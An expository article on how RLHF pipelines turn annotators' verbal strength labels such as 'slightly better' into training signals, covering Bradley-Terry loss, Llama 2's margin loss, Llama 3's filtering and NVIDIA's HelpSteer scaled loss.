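# How verbal labels for graded preferences distort the strength of feedback signals

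## From a felt preference to a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A judge compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Many developers also ask the judge how much better it is. The judge writes a comment or chooses a phrase from a short list, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Such a phrase is a verbal label for preference strength, which is how much better the judge finds one answer than the other.

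Most training methods cannot use a phrase directly. Developers convert it to a number, drop it, or pass it to a model as text. The strength that reaches training can therefore differ from the strength the judge felt. Surveys, forensic reports and risk warnings rely on similar phrases, and researchers in those fields studied how people use and interpret them well before language models existed.

### One comparison, from judge to model

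In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a typical pair of answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The judge prefers the first answer, which gives Rayleigh scattering as the cause and adds that the atmosphere scatters shorter, blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The second attributes the color to "the way light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff".

Judges record such a choice on different scales. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, which has no tie and so forces a direction. Both are Likert scales, ordered sets of responses named after the psychologist Rensis Likert. Much of this detail is discarded before training. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* notes that Anthropic still reduced its eight points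 to a binary signal (which answer won), and the lecture says almost everyone does the same.

The next stage produces a reward model. This is usually a language model with an added output layer that gives one number, the score r, for a request and an answer. To connect scores with judgments, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second as

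P(first preferred to second) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The reward gap is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. Only the gap counts: adding 10 to both scores changes nothing.

| Reward gap | Probability of the judge's choice | Value of the loss function |
|---|---|---|
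| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The last column shows −log σ(gap), the loss for each pair, whose average over all pairs training reduces. The loss is high when the reward model ranks a pair wrongly and close to zero once the gap passes 3. It doesn't depend on the judge's phrase, so at the same reward gap, a pair marked "slightly better" pushes the scores apart as strongly as one marked "much better", unless the developer changes the loss function, for instance by subtracting a label-dependent margin from the gap.

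The last stage trains the language model itself, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update raises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. Lambert writes the penalty as β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have shifted.

The size of the gaps between scores matters in policy training, where the scores trade off against the penalty. It would not matter for picking the best of ten finished answers, because doubling every score would leave the same answer on top. In policy training, the mathematical optimum multiplies the starting odds of the first answer over the second by e^(gap/β). With β at 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 2 by 7.4. An overstated preference therefore changes the model more than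 the judge's opinion warranted.

### What plain choices reveal about strength

The Bradley-Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often judges choose one answer over the other, so it yields numbers for strength even when judges only pick a winner. If judges choose the first answer 95 times in 100, the gap between the two answers' scores is about 3. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object that frequency and importance are different. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are the same, so the model assigns the same gap to both improvements.

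In practice, preference datasets also typically hold only one comparison for each pair of answers. They therefore can't show how often judges would prefer one answer to the other, and the reward model has to generalise from other pairs. For a similar reason, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) ask in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* why the Bradley-Terry model, first developed for matches among many players, should suit answers that judges compare so sparsely.

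Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training algorithm given only which answer won can always find the model the developer would most prefer. In their example, two candidate models are compared on three requests. The first wins on two of them through small improvements worth 0.2 each, and the second wins on the third by removing a medical error, an improvement worth 100. Counting wins favours the first model. This is a worst-case result and does not show how often real training runs go wrong in this way, but it explains why someone would want to record the strength of a preference.

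### Encoding and decoding

Recording the strength of a preference in words takes two steps. First, the judge encodes the felt strength as a phrase. Then the developer, who has usually never met the judge, decodes the phrase into a number, or a model decodes it by interpreting the words.

Verbal labels are hard to decode into numbers because they are ordinal, meaning they give only an order. "Better" is stronger than "slightly better", but the words don't specify how much stronger. An interval scale also has known distances between its points. Finishing times in a race form an interval scale, while finishing places are ordinal because they don't show how far apart the runners were. Coding three labels as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 2 and 10 keeps the same order, but a loss function that uses those numbers will train a different reward model in each case.

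Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that developers decide by intuition whether a strong preference should affect the model twice as much as a weak one, or three times as much. One of the methods they criticise treats each label as a probability, for example 95%, 85%, 75% and 65% for four labels from strongest to weakest. These percentages are evenly spaced, but under the Bradley-Terry formula they correspond to reward gaps of about 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. The step between the two strongest labels is therefore about two and a half times the step between the two weakest, a ratio that comes from the developer's choice of round percentages and that no judge expressed.

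Money is one candidate for an interval scale, since five dollars is worth five times one dollar, at least for small sums. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers what they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one and collected more than 25,000 of these judgments. On pairs held back from training, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. Some of that advantage is built in, because only the first model was trained on amounts. The labelers also didn't have to pay the sums they named. They reported that each judgment took only 6 to 10% longer, so the extra time is a weak reason to avoid the method.

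### Two annotators and one strength

Statisticians usually model encoding as a line divided by thresholds. Felt strength is a point on the line, and each threshold marks where a judge moves from one label to the next. Afsharrad and colleagues apply this model to reward gaps and estimate the thresholds from data instead of setting them by hand.

Two people may set different thresholds for the same labels. Suppose annotator A's thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better" are 0.5, 1 and 2 on a scale of preference strength, and annotator B's are 1, 2 and 3. Each annotator calls the answers about the same when the preference falls below their own lowest threshold.

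| Felt strength | Annotator A's label | Annotator B's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | slightly better | about the same |
| 1.2 | better | slightly better |
| 1.8 | better | slightly better |
| 2.5 | significantly better | better |
| 3.4 | significantly better | significantly better |

When A and B both feel a preference of strength 1.2, A says "better" and B says "slightly better". A developer then converts "slightly better" to 0.75 and "better" to 1.5, the midpoints of A's ranges. If felt strength and reward gap are on the same scale, the correct value for both is 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% preference. Instead, A's label enters training as an 82% preference and B's as 68%.

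The developer cannot detect this from the two labels, because B's milder phrase could also mean that B found the difference smaller. To tell which explanation is right, the developer would need more information, such as many answers from each annotator on the same pairs. Those answers can't be grouped by annotator if the dataset doesn't record who gave each label.

The example contains two kinds of distortion, and a third needs words that someone reads as words.

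- **Loss** occurs when different strengths share a label. A calls both 1.2 and 1.8 "better", and no decoding can separate them afterwards. (The term has nothing to do with the loss function.)
- **Error** occurs when one label stands for different strengths, depending on who used it or when, while the decoder gives it a single value. "Slightly better" covers 0.5 to 1 for A and 1 to 2 for B.
- **Addition** occurs when the phrase carries information that the judge's strength did not. A judge who ticks "slightly better" may mean only a small difference between two excellent answers, while a reader of the phrase may hear faint praise and conclude that neither answer was much good.

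Using more labels loses less information about the strength of a preference, since each label covers a narrower range, but it also creates more thresholds on which people can disagree. Cases near a threshold are a problem however many labels there are. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, argues that human preference is continuous and that forcing it into fixed points makes borderline ratings noisy. It cites an earlier video dataset in which agreement between annotators fell below 0.1 in one trial, on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

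### Whether the felt strength holds still

This assumes that the judge has a definite strength in mind before choosing a phrase, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that use stored information about their users, participants compared pairs of answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". This difference is in the direction one would expect if the labels track real differences in strength, but with so few cases it could be due to chance.

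Because the "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent, the researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that had favoured one answer. This was itself a decoding decision, in effect giving "much better" a weight of 1 and "slightly better" a weight of 0.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines ratings of how harmful a prompt is on a 100-point scale. Some annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart to prompts with equivalent meaning. One gave 100 to a mild description of animal abuse and 6 to an explicitly graphic version. Judgments like these may have no stable strength for a label to distort, in which case better decoding would not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the less drastic possibility that one person's labels shift with that person's state during the work. Annotator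 A in the example could have different thresholds in the morning and after several hours of work, which would introduce error within a single person's data.

### Four routes for words into training

Picking a label from a list is the most common way to turn a preference into a training signal. Its decoding is also the easiest to inspect, because the developer has to write down the numbers that the labels stand for. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of the wording they keep, from those that reduce a comparison to a single number to those that train the model on the full text of a critique.

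*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a method in which a model judges two answers and writes its reasons. The model's reward depends on whether it picked the right answer and on how far its core arguments overlap with those in a human's critique. A human comment such as "much clearer, though the last step is shaky" therefore affects training mainly through its arguments. Whether "much" has any effect depends on how the method extracts and matches those arguments, and a measure of overlap has no obvious way to represent degree.

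A developer can also condition a model on the feedback text itself, which means training it to produce an answer given what someone wrote about that answer. Tayal and colleagues describe a common version in which each training example joins a request, a critique of a first attempt and the revised answer. No one assigns a number to "slightly", so the model has to interpret the word. This avoids arbitrary margins but leaves the most room for the model to add meaning, because it has learned from ordinary text what else people tend to mean by such a phrase.

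The fourth route uses an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or compares answers in place of a person. The verbal labels are part of the judge's scale. NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes a judge that reasons about two answers, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair from 1 to 6, where 1 means that the first answer is far superior and 6 means that the second is. The judge was trained on rankings that used this scale, so it also learned to reproduce any error in how annotators used "far superior". *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which covers a later model, describes the same type of judge comparing every pair of answers generated for a prompt. The developers then aggregate the scores into rewards. Any tendency in how the judge uses the scale would recur across thousands of comparisons, whereas the tendencies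 of many human annotators might partly cancel out.

An LLM judge's agreement with human graders depends on the grading scale, even when the answers stay the same. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found the closest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on one from 0 to 10. Since the finer scale should lose less information, its weaker agreement suggests that people and models divide up eleven points less similarly than six.

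## Llama 2: four labels turned into four margins

For Llama 2, a family of language models released in July 2023, Meta turned verbal labels into numbers. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists the labels, the numbers tried for each one, and the effect on the reward model. Meta dropped the numbers a year later in Llama 3, but Afsharrad and colleagues still used the scheme as a baseline in 2026.

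### How Meta collected the labels

An annotator wrote a prompt and saw two answers. To make the answers differ, Meta took them from two variants of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The annotator had to pick one answer and then label it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last label could mean either that the annotator saw a tiny difference or that they didn't know which answer was better.

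Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a separate reward model for each.

In later batches, newer versions of the model supplied the answers, and annotators chose "negligibly better / unsure" much more often and "significantly better" less often. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the better models, since two good answers are hard to tell apart. The counts alone can't show whether annotators kept their thresholds fixed. Someone who sees only small differences for weeks may start to call the largest of them "significantly better".

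### Why the labels describe comparisons

Meta could instead have asked annotators to score each answer and subtracted one score from the other. Touvron and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly to get more varied prompts. Research published shortly afterwards suggests that comparisons have another advantage.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, judge answers in two formats. In one, the judge rated a single answer from 1 to 7. In the other, the judge saw two answers and chose one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings, so that an answer rated 5 beat an answer rated 4. The two formats gave different results in 59.4% of 500 comparisons by people and 58% of 42,000 comparisons by the model.

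In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner (45% of the human comparisons). The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of the human comparisons and 9% of those by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Ties were more common with ratings (41% of human comparisons, against 31% with rankings). About 80% of the answers scored above 4, so many pairs received the same score. A direct comparison can register a difference too small to change a rating by a whole point, and a label such as "slightly better" can record that the difference is small.

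The 60% figure also includes ordinary disagreement between people. When Bansal and colleagues compared rankings with rankings, one annotator matched the verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match whenever only one side said "equal". The same rule gives about 63% when human ratings are compared with human rankings. Changing the format therefore seems to have reduced agreement little more than changing the annotator alone would have. Disagreement between people can't explain the mismatches for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which supplied both the ratings and the rankings.

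Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on GPT-3.5-Turbo's feedback in each format and used them to pick the best of 64 answers from a small language model. Human judges compared the picks with answers from a reference model. The small model won 33.9% of these comparisons without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on rankings. When people instead rated each answer on its own, the advantage of rankings disappeared, with gains of 5 points for ratings and 4.3 for rankings. This gives reason to doubt that comparisons are better in general. The experiment also used plain choices, so it doesn't test whether adding strength labels to those choices helps.

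### The margin loss

Meta subtracted a margin m from the reward gap in the standard loss:

loss = −log σ(gap − m)

The label determined the margin, and the researchers tried two sets.

| Label | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|
| significantly better | 1 | 3 |
| better | 2/3 | 2 |
| slightly better | 1/3 | 1 |
| negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0 |

With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 between the two answers' scores produces the same loss as a gap of 0 does without a margin, so the reward model has to separate the scores much further before the loss becomes small.

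The gradient shows how strongly each pair pulls its scores apart during training. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is −σ(m − gap), so the pull has size σ(m − gap). With the large margins it takes these values:

| Current gap | significantly better (m = 3) | better (m = 2) | slightly better (m = 1) | negligibly better / unsure (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
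| 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The label has little effect on the gradient when the reward model ranks a pair badly wrong, as in the first row, and matters most when the model already ranks the pair correctly. At a gap of 1, the gradient from a "significantly better" pair is about 3.3 times as large as that from a "negligibly better" pair. At a gap of 3 it is more than ten times as large, and the ratio approaches e³, or about 20, as the gap grows. Some other developers multiply the loss by a fixed weight for each label, which keeps this ratio constant.

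A margin also changes what a reward gap means. Suppose four out of five judges prefer the first of two answers, and all five use the same label, with margin m. Training settles at the gap where the opposing gradients cancel, so 0.8 × σ(m − gap) = 0.2 × σ(m + gap).

| Label used by all five judges | Margin | Final gap | Preference implied by the Bradley-Terry formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 1.4 | 80% |
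| slightly better | 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| better | 2 | 3.1 | 96% |
| significantly better | 3 | 4.1 | 98% |

Without a margin, the reward gap reflects only the share of judges who chose the first answer, here 80%. With a margin, it also reflects how strongly they worded their choice. Whitfill and Slocum argue that frequency alone misses importance, so a defender of margins could say that combining the two is the purpose. The result still depends on the numbers chosen for the margins. In this example, replacing the large margin for "better" with the small one would lower the gap from 3.1 to 1.9 without any judge changing their mind.

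### What the margins changed in practice

To measure the effect, Touvron and colleagues trained the helpfulness reward model three times, with no margin, small margins and large margins. They then used comparisons held back from training to check how often each version scored the annotator's preferred answer higher.

| Label | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
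| better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains are small. Large margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowered it by 0.2 on the closest ones, while small margins were slightly more accurate overall. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the model, which would favour the large margins. They give no error ranges, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

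Accuracy is also a poor test of whether the margins convey preference strength, because it counts a pair as correct whenever the preferred answer scores higher, whether by 0.1 or by 10. A reward model could become more accurate with the margins and still represent preference strength worse than it would without them.

The reward scores changed more visibly. With margins, the model gave more extreme scores, which formed a high group and a low group. Touvron and colleagues call this a "binary split pattern" and found it more pronounced with large margins. Judging by the gradient, this probably happens because the margins keep pushing scores apart in pairs that the model already ranks correctly. This is awkward for a method that adds information about degree, since answers of middling quality should have middling scores.

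How much this matters depends on the training method. Through the fourth version of its chat model, Meta relied on rejection sampling, which trains the model on the highest-scoring of several answers, so only the order of the scores mattered. Meta then added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the size of each score affects the update. Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards and recommended future work on calibration. They whitened the scores before PPO, which normally means rescaling them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Whitening corrects scores that are too large overall, but it doesn't merge scores that have split into two groups.

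In a more reassuring check by Meta, three annotators rated single answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' average scores matched these ratings well. But an average can rise smoothly even when individual scores are split into a high and a low group, because better answers fall in the high group more often.

### What the numbers assume about the phrases

Both sets of margins space the labels equally, so the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "significantly better", though no annotator said the steps were equal. The ablation allows a rough check. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the four accuracies without a margin correspond to gaps of about 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.3. The steps between these gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so the largest is between "better" and "significantly better". These figures can't replace the margins, because accuracy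 also depends on how well the reward model has learned the task, but they don't support equal steps.

A second assumption is that every annotator means the same thing by a given phrase. Annotators A and B from the earlier example both felt a preference of strength 1.2, but A would have called it "better" and B "slightly better". Under the large set, A's label receives a margin of 2 and B's a margin of 1. At a gap of 1, their identical preferences produce feedback signals of strength 0.73 and 0.50.

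Meta screened its annotators. One test had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates passed if they agreed with Meta's own team on more than 26. This may have brought their standards closer together, though candidates gave grades and rankings rather than using the four labels. Considerable disagreement remained when Meta evaluated the finished models. Three annotators compared each pair of answers on a seven-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of this disagreement was about which answer was better, so the scores overstate how differently people used the phrases.

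The margins also depend only on the label, not on the task. Yet the safety reward model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of "significantly better" pairs in the safety test set, while the helpfulness model agreed on 80.7% in its own. The phrase may mark a larger difference in safety, where one answer can be dangerous and the other harmless, or safety may be easier to learn. Using the same margins for both tasks assumes, without testing, that the phrase marks the same difference in each.

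Afsharrad and colleagues object more generally that the margins are not based on a model of how people assign labels, and that developers have to retune them whenever the labels change.

### Llama 3 keeps the labels and drops the margins

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators still chose from four levels, but the lowest was now "marginally better". Annotators who couldn't decide no longer had a label for their uncertainty and had to report a small difference. "Marginally" and "slightly" are also close in meaning in ordinary English, so the threshold between them may vary a good deal from person to person.

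Meta also removed the margin from the loss because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling", though the paper gives no figures for this. One plausible reason is that a larger dataset contains more comparisons of similar answers, so the reward model can infer more about the strength of a preference from how often one kind of answer wins.

The labels now served mainly as a filter. Meta trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest, both for the reward model and for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model's scores. The two labels it kept had the same effect on the loss. The four labels had therefore gone from margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 to weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

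There is a case for removing the pairs with weak preferences, because many of their labels were close to random. In the Llama 2 ablation, the reward model without margins agreed with annotators on only 59.8% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.5% of the closest pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Touvron and colleagues also found that annotators agreed with each other less on such pairs.

Training a reward model only on clear wins also removes the evidence that some answers are nearly equal, so the model has no examples from which to learn how small the gap between similar answers should be. This problem probably grows as the chat model improves, because close pairs make up more of the data, as they did during the Llama 2 project. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) criticised Meta's approach for wasting judgments that annotators had spent extra time on.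 In its experiments, replacing some of the clear preferences with ties improved the reward model, even though the total number of training examples stayed the same. Near-ties can therefore be useful training data, at least in moderate amounts.

Filtering also makes the training data depend heavily on a single threshold, the strength at which an annotator starts saying "better." If annotator A starts at 1 and annotator B at 2, the filter keeps A's preferences between 1 and 2 but drops B's. When both judge the same number of pairs, A contributes more of the training data, and the reward model reflects A's preferences more than B's, even though the loss ignores how strong the remaining labels are.

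Edits may have brought some small differences back into the data. Llama 3's annotators could improve the answer they had chosen, and Meta then ranked the edited version above the original and the original above the rejected answer. The edited version's rank didn't depend on a strength label, so a light correction and a complete rewrite both counted as better, with no difference in degree.

Meta applied a similar cut-off when it compared Llama 3 with competing models. Human judges used a seven-point scale, and only "better" or "much better" counted as a win, so a model whose answers were always rated "slightly better" would have had a win rate of zero.

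## HelpSteer: testing the distances between labels

NVIDIA kept strength labels in its training loss after Meta had dropped them, and it published the labelled data. Llama 2 had left open how far apart "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are, and whether using those distances improves a reward model. Researchers could address both questions with NVIDIA's data by comparing several ways of turning the same phrases into numbers.

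### Three labels with written rules

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to score each pair of answers from −3 to 3. Negative scores favour the first answer and positive scores the second. A score of ±1 means "slightly better", ±2 means "better", and ±3 means "much better".

The researchers left zero off the scale to discourage neutral ratings. Annotators could also choose "Neither response is valid" when both answers were too bad to compare.

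Under the guidelines, annotators use "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste, but must not use it when the answers differ in correctness or in following instructions. "Better" applies when one answer is clearly stronger but the other is still acceptable, and "much better" when one is correct and the other is incorrect. If two answers are otherwise equal, annotators should call the shorter one "slightly better".

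Rules like these probably bring annotators' thresholds closer together, but they make the label depend on the kind of difference as well as its size. A pair qualifies for "much better" when one answer is correct and the other is incorrect, whether the error is a wrong date in an essay or a wrong drug dose, although the wrong dose matters far more. Because of the rule for ties, annotators also choose "slightly better" for some pairs when they feel no difference.

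Annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness before comparing the answers. The combined strength scores correlated at 0.90 with the differences between these ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the combined score favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons recorded differences that the ratings did not.

### What the filter removes

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, assigned three to five people to each pair. Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs whose three scores spanned more than 2 points. Another 22% averaged to zero, and they left those out of training too.

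They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the distance between the two ratings.

| Data | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 0.489 |
| Three closest judgments, wide spreads removed | 0.843 |
| The same, without pairs averaging zero | 0.878 |

Some of this rise is automatic, because the filter selects scores that are close together. The filter also treats disagreement about the winner differently from disagreement about strength. Two people who prefer the same answer can differ by at most 2 points, so the limit on spread removes only pairs where someone preferred the other answer. A pair with opposite verdicts passes the limit only if all three people said "slightly better". Their scores then average a third of a point, which rounds to zero, and the pair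 is dropped. The retained annotators in the training data therefore always agree on the winner.

This makes the 0.878 hard to interpret. If two annotators always picked the same winner but chose one of the three strength labels at random, their kappa would still be 0.86 with distances taken from the label numbers, or 0.77 with distances counted in steps between the six options. High agreement after filtering is therefore weak evidence that annotators mean the same thing by "better".

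The filter can also erase differences in how people use the labels. If five annotators give scores of 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, the pair receives a 1, and the two "much better" ratings are lost. Averaging has a similar effect, since scores of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same result as three scores of 2.

Filtering did improve scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The best comparable model scored 93.7 with the filter, 92.7 with the wide-spread pairs put back, and 92.3 when the researchers also used every annotation. RewardBench doesn't measure the size of the reward gap, so these results support removing pairs with disputed winners but don't show whether the filter harms information about strength.

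### Two vendors and four kinds of task

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same labels and filter on a larger collection, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators. Kappa after filtering was 0.890. NVIDIA's dataset page lists individual scores from up to three annotators per pair, so the outlying fourth and fifth judgments appear to be missing from the release.

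The labels were distributed very differently across the subsets, one of which covers languages other than English.

| Data | Annotation company | Source of prompts | Most common scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | near −2 and 2 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | near 0 |

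Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, while Translated's annotators hedged more. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller differences between answers. The company and the source of prompts can't fully explain the differences, because HelpSteer2 and the code subset share both and still have different distributions. Scale AI may have changed its instructions between the projects, or answers to coding requests may really differ more. This is the same problem as with annotators A and B, but between companies rather than individuals.

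### Whether stronger labels predict agreement

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) used HelpSteer3's individual scores to check whether the strength labels carry information. They set aside one annotator's score for a pair. If the other annotators agreed on the winner, the researchers averaged the strength of their labels and checked whether the held-out annotator had picked the same winner.

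| Average strength of the other labels | Held-out votes | Agreement on the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between weak and strong evidence is 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 4.3. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger labels predict more reproducible verdicts when the other annotators agree. They add that the audit doesn't establish equal distances between labels. Agreement would rise in the same way if the true strengths were 1, 2 and 10.

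NVIDIA's filter weakens even the narrower conclusion. If one of the other annotators said "better" or "much better", a held-out vote for the opposite answer would be at least 3 points away, and the filter would have removed it. Disagreement is therefore impossible in the two lower rows of the table, whatever the labels mean. The dissenting votes (about 118) can only come from trios in which two people found one answer slightly better and the third found the other slightly better.

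Llama 2's results are better evidence that the labels carry information. Meta's reward model agreed with annotators far more often on "significantly better" pairs than on the closest pairs, and NVIDIA's filter did not affect those results. A fair version of the audit would need HelpSteer's judgments from before NVIDIA filtered them.

### Multiplying the loss instead of shifting it

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained reward models with three loss functions. In the formulas, m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

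- Plain: −log σ(gap)
- Margin: −log σ(gap − m)
- Scaled: −m × log σ(gap)

The scaled loss treats a "much better" pair as if it appeared three times in the data. It doesn't require a minimum gap. For a pair with that label, the three losses are:

| Reward gap | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

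The scaled loss is low for correct rankings and very high for bad mistakes. Wang and colleagues worry that the margin loss, which is 2.13 for a pair the model already ranks correctly, could push the model away from correct predictions. It can't do so for that pair, because the gradient only widens the gap in the correct direction. Any harm would have to come from the update's effect on other pairs.

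Under the scaled loss, a strength label works like a number of votes. Suppose four of five judges prefer the first answer. If all five use the same label, the weights cancel and the reward gap settles at 1.4, the ordinary Bradley-Terry value for an 80% preference. If the four say "slightly better" and the fifth says "much better" for the other answer, the weighted vote is 4 to 3, and the gap falls to 0.3, which implies a 57% preference. The assumed distance between labels makes one "much better" count as much as three "slightly better" judgments, a ratio no annotator agreed to.

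The RewardBench scores favour the scaled loss:

| Starting model | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Reward model trained on helpfulness ratings, itself scoring 93.0 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Only the scaled loss improved on the model trained on ratings. But when training started from Llama, the scaled loss scored highest in just one of RewardBench's four categories, difficult chat comparisons. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, and they give no error ranges. When they used the three losses in DPO instead, the language models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, with uncertainties of about 2.5 points.

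The gain could also have little to do with the distances between labels. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 give more influence to the more reliable labels. An improvement for that reason would show that "much better" is more trustworthy than "slightly better", but not that it is three times as strong. The researchers don't report results for any other weights.

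HelpSteer3's reward models use the scaled loss because of the HelpSteer2 result. Yet the HelpSteer3 paper calls RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best recent reward models, because leading scores exceed 95% and superficial cues such as formatting can reveal the right answer. Wang and colleagues recommend RM-Bench instead, where a wrong answer may differ from the right one by a single word, but they don't repeat the loss comparison on that benchmark.

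### Training on the annotators' reasons

HelpSteer2's annotators also wrote an explanation of each choice, averaging four sentences. Some wrote that the two answers were equal, although the scale forced them to pick a winner. Wang and colleagues trained a model to read two answers, write a justification like the annotators' and end with a verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench. A version trained to output only the number of the better answer scored 90.0, and the reward models trained on strength scores reached 91.5 to 92.7.

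The written reasons therefore lowered accuracy by 1.9 points within the same type of model. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that annotators wrote in free form, so more structured comments might work better. The test also measures only whether the model picks the preferred response, so it can't show whether the model learned anything about the strength of a preference from a phrase such as "slightly better because".

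### Phrases read as probabilities

A soft label treats the phrase as a probability p that the preferred answer is better. The loss then has two parts:

loss = −p × log σ(gap) − (1 − p) × log σ(−gap)

The second part of the loss keeps the gap from growing too large, so the loss is lowest where σ(gap) equals p. For a phrase read as 75%, that gap is 1.1. The margin and scaled losses have no such minimum for a single pair, because a wider gap always reduces them.

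Liu and colleagues define p as the share of the population that would prefer the answer. For soft labels to be unbiased, annotators' labels, once converted to numbers, must average out to p for every pair of answers. The researchers call this assumption "wisdom of the crowd". The name goes back to Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

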